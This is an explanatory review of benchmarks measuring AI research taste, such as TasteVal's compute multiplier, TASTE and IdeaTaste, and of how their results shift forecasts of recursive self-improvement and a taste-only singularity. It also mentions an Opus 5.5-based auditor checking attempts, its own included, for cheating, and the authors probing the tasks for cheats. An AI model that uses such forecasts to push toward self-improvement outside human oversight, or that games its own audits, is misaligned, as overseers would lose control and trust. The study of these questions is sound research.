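| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
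| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose multiplier has an interval entirely above 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused the same task, so their results cover the other seven. Scoring every contestant on those seven barely changes either model's multiplier.

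The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks are in the test. A different set of tasks would tend to raise or lower all the models' multipliers together. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since GPT-5.2 came out that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Two trend lines fit the data much better than one, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The date of the change is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn randomly resampled the data many times, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and mostly on nearby releases in the rest.

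The fast trend also held under various changes to the method, including leaving out the two newest models. But it covers only about three doublings, from 0.28 to 2.30, in under ten months.

Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), with no significant acceleration.

### Why final scores did not speed up

Compute efficiency can accelerate while final scores improve steadily, because early experiments usually bring larger gains than later ones. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the best expert's score, which reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. The table shows the results for models that stay ahead of the expert by a constant amount.

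| Model's lead in score | Hours to match the expert's final score | Compute multiplier | Model's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 8 | 1.3 |

On a hypothetical curve where each extra 0.1 in the final score doubles the compute multiplier, a model with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 would have a final score of 1.12, close to Opus 5.5's actual 1.14.

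If the curve also flattens, the same gain in score saves more compute at higher scores. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the final score rose by 0.48 and the compute multiplier grew fourfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by 0.44, but the multiplier grew eightfold.

The break in the trend may therefore come partly from models reaching scores that took the experts many hours to improve on. It doesn't have to mean that models suddenly started improving faster at research. A check with smaller budgets fits this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every attempt earlier, at a point where scores tend to rise more steeply, the recent doubling time became longer, though it stayed within the original 95% interval for all budgets of at least 10 hours.

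The compute multiplier is the better measure of whether taste can replace experiments, because it shows how much less compute a lab would need to reach a given result. But a lab that already has 40 hours of compute may care more about the quality of its result. By that measure, Opus 5.5's judgment led to only about 14% more improvement over the weak solution than the best expert achieved.

The two measures would differ even more if AI systems found easy improvements quickly and then stopped finding new ones. *Does AI speed up research?* compares such systems to a cheap robot that picks only the low apples on a tree. It estimates that in March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth.

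TasteVal shows only limited signs of this. Older models such as o1 often made little progress after their first valid solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Newer models keep improving for longer. After 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still raising their score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models if both had had more compute.

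### How people and models used the chip

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5. They usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment. The experts cancelled about five experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, typically because of a bug, so it rarely abandoned an idea that was going badly.

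Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Fable 5.1 still used less compute than the experts on average. One possible reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scoring has little noise, so mistaking a lucky run for progress does less harm than usual. Fable 5.1's advantage might shrink or disappear in research where results vary more between identical runs.

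None of the models' submissions contained an invented component. Most submissions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 tuned a known recipe, while most above that level combined several published methods. Each model before GPT-5.6 Sol changed the structure of a known method in at most one of its 30 submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### More thinking on the same compute

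Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so TasteVal can test whether more thinking reduces the need for experiments. Opus 5 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It therefore seems to need less than half as much compute at maximum effort as at low effort to get the same result.

Jaffe and Sherburn then tried to make Opus 5 think more by not letting it idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. With this change, it searched the literature more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. On the six tasks used for this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5 at maximum effort and cost 53% more. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not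 have helped.

This experiment comes close to testing whether better judgment acts like extra labour or multiplies the value of every experiment. With the additional thinking, Opus 5 was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, as one would expect if more labour could make up for weaker judgment. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out a sizeable difference, and Opus 5.5 didn't get the extra thinking. A proper test would give both models the extra thinking and check whether Opus 5.5's lead returned.

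### Working without a visible score

Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that contestants knew a hidden test would grade their work but didn't know how. They also removed the validation data and scores.

| Model | Multiplier with visible scoring | Multiplier with hidden scoring | Share remaining | 95% interval for the share |
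|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19% to 104% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13% to 110% |

Hiding the scoring from the models roughly halved the multiplier, although neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The baseline comes from experts who could see their scores and would probably have done worse without them, so the hidden-scoring figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

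Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the final score poorly. Building a good test could matter a great deal in less tidy research, because a researcher with a misleading test will choose the wrong experiments however carefully she ranks them.

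### Predicting 1,173 results

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four tasks. Each model saw the task, the proposed experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the new score. To make errors comparable, the researchers divided each one by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. For example, if those scores had changed by 2 points on average, a prediction off by 1 point had an error of 0.5.

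Always predicting the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and always predicting the best score so far gave 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because the results are noisy. To measure this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each, and found that the lowest possible error was at least 0.21. The best models had errors of around 0.4, about halfway between those of the two simple forecasts and 0.21.

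Models' errors have fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This slow improvement suggests that better numerical predictions explain only part of the recent rise in the compute multiplier. Models may also have become better at proposing experiments or learning from results, which this test doesn't measure.

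The two trends aren't directly comparable, though. A small improvement in accuracy saves more runs when accuracy is already high, so a steady decline in prediction errors could still save compute at an increasing rate.

### How strong the human baseline is

With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task is the best attempt among only about three people. Using the best attempt makes the baseline harder to beat, especially as each model's result includes its bad attempts. But three other experts might have set a much higher or lower standard. The 95% intervals don't include this uncertainty because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while keeping the experts' results fixed.

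A few outstanding researchers could therefore have reduced every recent model's multiplier. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), a Brazilian news report, TasteVal's developers acknowledge that their experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. A stronger baseline would probably affect the doubling time less, because it would lower the models' multipliers together.

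Working through the Coder may also have been harder for people than for models. The system rejected an average of 5.6 of each expert's experiments, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Three quarters of the experts' rejected descriptions lacked necessary detail, and their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last 10 hours of compute as the experts got used to the format. Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider this clear evidence of a handicap, because rejected experiments use no compute.

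Not seeing the code could still have put the experts at a disadvantage, since researchers often learn from their own programs and logs. All 24 experts asked an AI assistant about the Coder's progress, typically 28 times per attempt, while 31% of the models' attempts included no questions. To check whether separating the roles hurt a model, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write and run its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. This suggests that the separation didn't hurt models, but it doesn't show how the experts would have done with direct access.

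An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost far less, averaging $282 compared with $9,123 for an expert, so models might do considerably better if they could spend as much as the experts. At the assumed $2.50 an hour, a full 40 hours on the chip accounts for only about $100 of either figure. The experts' time was therefore much more expensive than compute in TasteVal, but takeoff forecasts are about companies with abundant AI labour and scarce compute. For those companies, the multiplier matters more than the saving on salaries.

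### Small tasks, quick answers

TasteVal's tasks are much smaller than the work that would matter most in a takeoff. Each needs only one chip, and scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes. TasteVal accurately compares judgment on small problems, but the same models might be much less efficient when each experiment takes weeks and there is only enough compute to run tests on smaller models.

The compute multiplier also covers only serial compute, while AI companies run many experiments at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' advantage is probably growing faster for parallel experiments, in which case real progress would be faster than their trend. They offer no measurements of this.

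TasteVal does not test problem selection. Models may be weaker at that, since *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that they were worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals for safety research.

Because the tasks are secret, models probably hadn't seen the answers, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or the scoring has flaws. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such problems themselves, partly by trying to cheat, and had a person attempt each task before recruiting the experts.

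The test relies on Anthropic's models in several roles. A different Coder could change both the multipliers and the trend, and Anthropic's models may be better than other companies' models at instructing Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra's third place suggests that any such advantage isn't decisive. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 also checked every attempt for cheating, including those by Opus 5.5 itself, and flagged none of the official submissions from the four strongest models. The researchers manually reviewed the flagged submissions, but this wouldn't catch violations that the auditor missed.

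TasteVal also isn't fully independent of the forecasts it might be used to support. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, whose model gives taste a central role, helped design it. Their involvement probably made the results easier to use in their model and doesn't affect how the scores were calculated, but it is another reason to want an independent replication.

### Responses since October

Early responses have mostly discussed what the results imply. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) cited TasteVal and recent AI results in mathematics as reasons to expect that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, will become possible in 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5. In May he had put the chance of this happening by 2027 at 30% and thought the end of 2028 more likely, according to Exame.

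Exame points out that none of the models had to train a successor or decide how to change its own design. It adds that Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times as good as a researcher at every kind of research.

Neither response includes a new test. Without the tasks, nobody outside P-Zero Research can repeat the study exactly, but another group could write similar tasks and recruit its own experts. More experts per task would help most with uncertainty about the human baseline, and more tasks would narrow the published intervals.

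A later METR study, as reported in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. TasteVal's highest multiplier rose about nineteenfold between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, so there is no sign that a company's progress speeds up in proportion to the multiplier.

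This is weak evidence against a large effect from taste, because Opus 5 was the first model whose average beat TasteVal's experts. Before Opus 5, a company with good researchers had less to gain from letting models choose its experiments. The twofold increase may also have other causes. Critics of the METR study noted that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities, and that the company's redactions make the finding hard to check.

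## Proposals and projects judged by experts

TasteVal does not test problem selection, the choice of which questions deserve months of work, and no benchmark score exists for it. Researchers have instead compared models' judgments with experts' preferences and with the work that scientists later published. They have also had agents carry out whole projects for experts to review. Models do much worse on most of these tests than on TasteVal.

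### Predicting which proposal experts prefer

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 AI safety research proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each proposal, such as why a model that resists known attacks in testing still fails against new ones in use. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45 in all. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals per question for the experts to judge.

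The judges were ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, but it reached 68% for judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion.

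To get clear answers, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside the discussion agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, which is TASTE's estimate of expert accuracy. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, narrowly above chance, and every other model was within two standard deviations of chance.

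Even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain. If 19 unrelated judges guessed on 92 independent pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The actual pairs overlap because they include only 50 proposals, which adds to the uncertainty. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

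Models changed their preferences when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the motivating question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Examples of researchers' past preferences helped only some models. Models given these examples often just checked which techniques the researcher liked.

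### Whether experts are the right target

Baig and colleagues chose expert preferences because much safety research concerns future AI systems, so nobody can yet check its value. A model that predicts those preferences could also give researchers useful feedback on their plans. But the 77% measures how often researchers agree with one another, which doesn't establish that they are right.

If the researchers on both sides of the comparison are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they would agree 77% of the time when each picks the better proposal 87% of the time. A judge with perfect taste would then score only 87% on TASTE, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal 64% of the time. Noisy labels would therefore explain little of the models' poor performance. But if researchers share a mistaken belief, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a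 model that avoided the mistake would lose marks.

In 23% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, the researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle disagreements about empirical expectations, and rereading the proposal could settle those caused by misreading. Disagreements about weights have no right answer until someone decides the goal of the research.

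In an earlier study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reproduces the scores. Reviewers first rated the model's ideas as more likely to be effective, giving them 6.00 and the experts' ideas 4.83. After seeing results, reviewers gave the model's ideas 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The overall score fell by 1.98 for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the experts'.

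Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is now mainly evidence about reviewers. A model trained to match their first impressions would have learned to prefer ideas that turned out to be no better.

### Models approve too many weak plans

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the narrower judgment of whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labeled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the paper, and left out papers with middling scores. The table gives averages for 12 models.

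| Instruction to the model | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

The stricter instruction made models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose a laboratory has one of each and funds the one the model approves, tossing a coin if both get the same verdict. It would fund the sound proposal 59% of the time with the standard instruction and 58% with the stricter one. GPT-5.4 did best on this measure with the standard instruction, at 70%, but it rejected every proposal with the stricter one.

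The conference reviewers had seen the results, which might have made the models' task unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. With the standard instruction, models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound. Models do notice glaring faults. When 100 sound proposals were altered so that the hypothesis and experiments no longer matched, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. These models have difficulty with subtler flaws, but they are all older than the ones that beat TasteVal's experts.

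### Familiar topics, different methods

A laboratory may also want models to suggest research directions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared the more than 90,000 proposals the models wrote with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. Two human papers also seldom share an idea, so the benchmark uses the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the models reached 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left them far below the human level.

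The models usually found the right topics but proposed different ways of tackling them. In one comparison, a model's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. Concrete approaches matched even less often. For example, one 2026 paper studies models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Fetching an expert from slower memory takes time, so the paper's method retrains the part of the model that chooses experts to favour recently used ones. An AI proposal for the same problem leaves the model unchanged and tries to predict which experts it will need. Either approach might work, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which is better.

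Scoring models on how many human ideas they match, like scoring them on citation counts, rewards them for following what interests other researchers. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas but wrote the proposals that experts rated lowest. Zhong and colleagues got those ratings from 11 reviewers, who read 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half model proposals, without knowing the source.

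| Average rating out of 100 | 2026 papers | Model proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that didn't. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions, not opportunities that researchers had overlooked.

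That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the papers. Their researchers had already carried out the work and could drop plans that failed, while nobody had tried the models' proposals. When a model had written the proposal, the reviewers correctly guessed so 86% of the time, which may have lowered their ratings. Most of the six models are also small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

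### Choosing among their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies of itself. It ranked each set of five and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold it had set. Separate AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and thought 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

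An agent's top choice turned out to be the most valued of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well, with the top choice ahead by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15).

Agents also tended to rank experiments higher when their results were likely to pass the threshold. 47% of first choices passed, compared with 29% of last choices. This preference may waste some compute on experiments with predictable results.

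Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average pass rate on the other papers, so they had some skill. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, which means the agents gained no measurable advantage from searching the literature and having access to the paper's code. No people made the same choices or forecasts, so the test can't show whether researchers would do better.

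### Two unpublished research questions

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how well the project will go. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead had agents do the whole project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and additional computing power for experiments. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed in character. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

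The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it committed to a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist.

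Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human experts and never recommended the final drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent found a suitable real-world dataset and used up its budget in just over two days.

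These results are early evidence because they cover only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published their reviews and most of their records for others to check.

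### Clear goals and 150 attempts

The same model did far better when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave it a clear goal in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents based on Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or stating falsehoods under pressure. Public benchmarks measure all ten. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and shared them with the other agents.

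The best methods also reduced all ten faults on benchmarks the agents had never seen. In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released model scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours per fault. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the faults, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not measurably change their final scores.

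The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. The researchers also supplied only about four ideas per fault, so if the agents' ideas had been merely as good, the agents would have had an even chance of beating the best human idea within four attempts. At a steady pace, they would make about 20 attempts in 6.4 hours. The result therefore shows that fast, cheap search with feedback works well, but it isn't evidence that the agents' individual ideas were better.

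### Why fixed tasks and open proposals give such different results

Differences between models can't explain the contrast, because Opus 4.8 had both good and bad results. It came close to TasteVal's experts and found better training methods than 28 researchers had proposed, but it scored near chance on TASTE and wrote two papers that experts rejected.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference. An agent working on a fixed task learns whether one idea worked before it chooses the next, so a bad choice may waste only half an hour. Someone judging a fellowship proposal must evaluate four months of work without seeing any results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring in TasteVal, models' compute multipliers fell by about half. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on one fault, compared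 with 23.3% when they could read them, although each percentage comes from a single run.

Opus 5.5 did better than TasteVal's experts with half as many experiments, so making more attempts can't fully explain its advantage. It must have proposed better experiments or learned more from each one.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also received plenty of feedback, but as written criticism. An agent can tell from a score whether its latest change helped, but after a review with a dozen objections, it has to work out which ones are fatal and whether its next draft has fixed them. To write a publishable paper, an agent must also decide how much evidence is enough, and these agents failed to do that.

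Clear scores also make it easier for AI companies to train models on a task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes important tasks without clear scoring criteria, and that people and AI systems may overlook the same errors in this work. Training a model on experts' approval could then teach it to make mistakes that experts find convincing.

The two kinds of test also define success differently. In TasteVal, a model can beat the experts because the score doesn't depend on their opinion. If TasteVal instead graded models' experiments on similarity to the experts' experiments, a model with better ideas would lose marks for every difference. TASTE grades models on agreement with experts, so its results show that models don't share safety researchers' preferences, but not whether the models would choose worse projects.

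To find out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a sample of the pairs. The original fellowship proposals allowed for up to $15,000 of compute a month, so testing 20 pairs on that scale would take 40 four-month projects and up to $2.4 million in compute alone.

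## What the measurements change in takeoff models

Without such a trial, forecasters have no measurement of problem selection. They do have TasteVal's compute multiplier, which measures taste on a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn put its growth rate into two existing models of AI progress, and the results of both shifted towards a self-sustaining acceleration. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The growth rate comes from about ten months of data, and earlier data would have shifted the results the other way.

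### Taste per point of capability

Both forecasting models tie taste to general capability rather than to time, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI system's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since then (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8).

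Doublings became 4.7 times as fast in December 2025 when measured by calendar time, and 3.4 times as fast when measured by ECI. Faster progress in general capability therefore explains only a small part of the acceleration. Most of it comes from each ECI point adding more to the multiplier than before, perhaps because models had reached scores that the experts needed many hours to improve on.

### The chance of a taste-only singularity

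In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity happens if AI taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, taste doubled about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that guess with 4.6 points, kept his other parameters and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's guess (about 8 points) | TasteVal's rate (4.6 points) |
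|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Under Kokotajlo's guess, about half the simulations reach the threshold, so a moderate change in the rate moves many of them across it. The arrival date is less sensitive because superintelligence can also arrive without a taste-only singularity. In the AI Futures Project's December announcement, Lifland argued that automating chip production and the wider economy, which the model omits, would make a takeoff within three years more likely in those cases.

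TasteVal's 95% interval includes Kokotajlo's guess, so the measurement doesn't show that he was wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn report the share of simulations that reach a singularity for only two rates. A rough interpolation gives estimates for other rates, assuming that the rate needed for a singularity follows a lognormal distribution across simulations.

| ECI points per doubling of taste | Where the rate comes from | Simulations with a taste-only singularity |
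|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Fast end of TasteVal's interval | about 98%, interpolated |
| 4.6 | TasteVal since December 2025 | 88% |
| 8 | Kokotajlo's guess | 51% |
| 8.8 | Slow end of TasteVal's interval | about 43%, interpolated |
| 15.7 | TasteVal before December 2025 | about 8%, interpolated |

A forecaster who ran TasteVal in November 2025 would have concluded that Kokotajlo's guess was far too fast. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

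### A threshold of 15% per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, gives a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

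The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes the return ln 3/ln 3, or 1. It also estimates that ECI rises by 6.5 points whenever algorithms become *e* (about 2.72) times as efficient. The remaining quantity, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

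Cunningham and his colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per ECI point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By the time Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, ECI had risen 16 points, and (ln 4)/16 is about 0.087. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising.

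The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that rate with the same growth in inputs would lower the threshold to 0.07, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would be higher if research inputs are growing faster than assumed, which is plausible because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the nine economists, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

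In this model, more capable AI helps research by getting more work from each unit of compute that runs AI researchers. The equations include no way for experiments to become more informative. The paper lists research taste as a subject for future work. It also argues that nobody understands how people, AI and experiments combine to produce progress, and that measuring the overall effect directly could avoid this problem. Such a measurement would include the effect of taste without a separate term for it.

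### Adding taste to the condition

Jaffe and Sherburn add the missing term. If taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points, each point raises effective experiment compute by ln 2/4.6 = 0.151, or about 15%. They weight this by experiments' share of research spending. The economic reasoning is that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

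The condition becomes

γ × *s*_AI + 0.151 × *s*_exp > 0.154

where *s*_AI and *s*_exp are the shares of spending on AI researchers and on experiments. The number γ is the return to researcher quality, meaning how much each ECI point adds to the work of an AI researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn don't print the condition in this form, but it reproduces their results.

If a fully automated laboratory splits its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, the condition holds when γ exceeds 0.157. If experiments take 95% of spending, γ has to exceed 0.21, so Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that 0.21 is enough for almost any split. Cunningham and his colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and most of that range meets the condition. Taste alone narrowly fails to meet it, at 0.151 against a required 0.154.

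The range for γ is weak evidence. It combines two studies of how far extra computation when running a model can replace better training, and the studies used different tasks and different generations of models.

The result also depends on full automation, because better AI doesn't make the money spent on people go further. The next table gives the γ required at different rates of taste improvement, for the automated laboratory and for one that splits its spending equally among the three inputs.

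| ECI points per doubling of taste | Gain in effective experiment compute per point | γ required, no spending on people | γ required, a third of spending on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.224 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4.6 | 0.151 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 8.8 | 0.079 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 15.7 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

At TasteVal's central rate, a laboratory that still spends a third of its money on people needs a γ just above the top of the economists' range to meet the condition. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that such a laboratory could meet it only if γ were in the upper half of the range and experiments took less than about 30% of spending. Experiments currently appear to take a larger share than that. The economists' paper cites one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and another, by Josh You of Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in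 2024 went on experiments.

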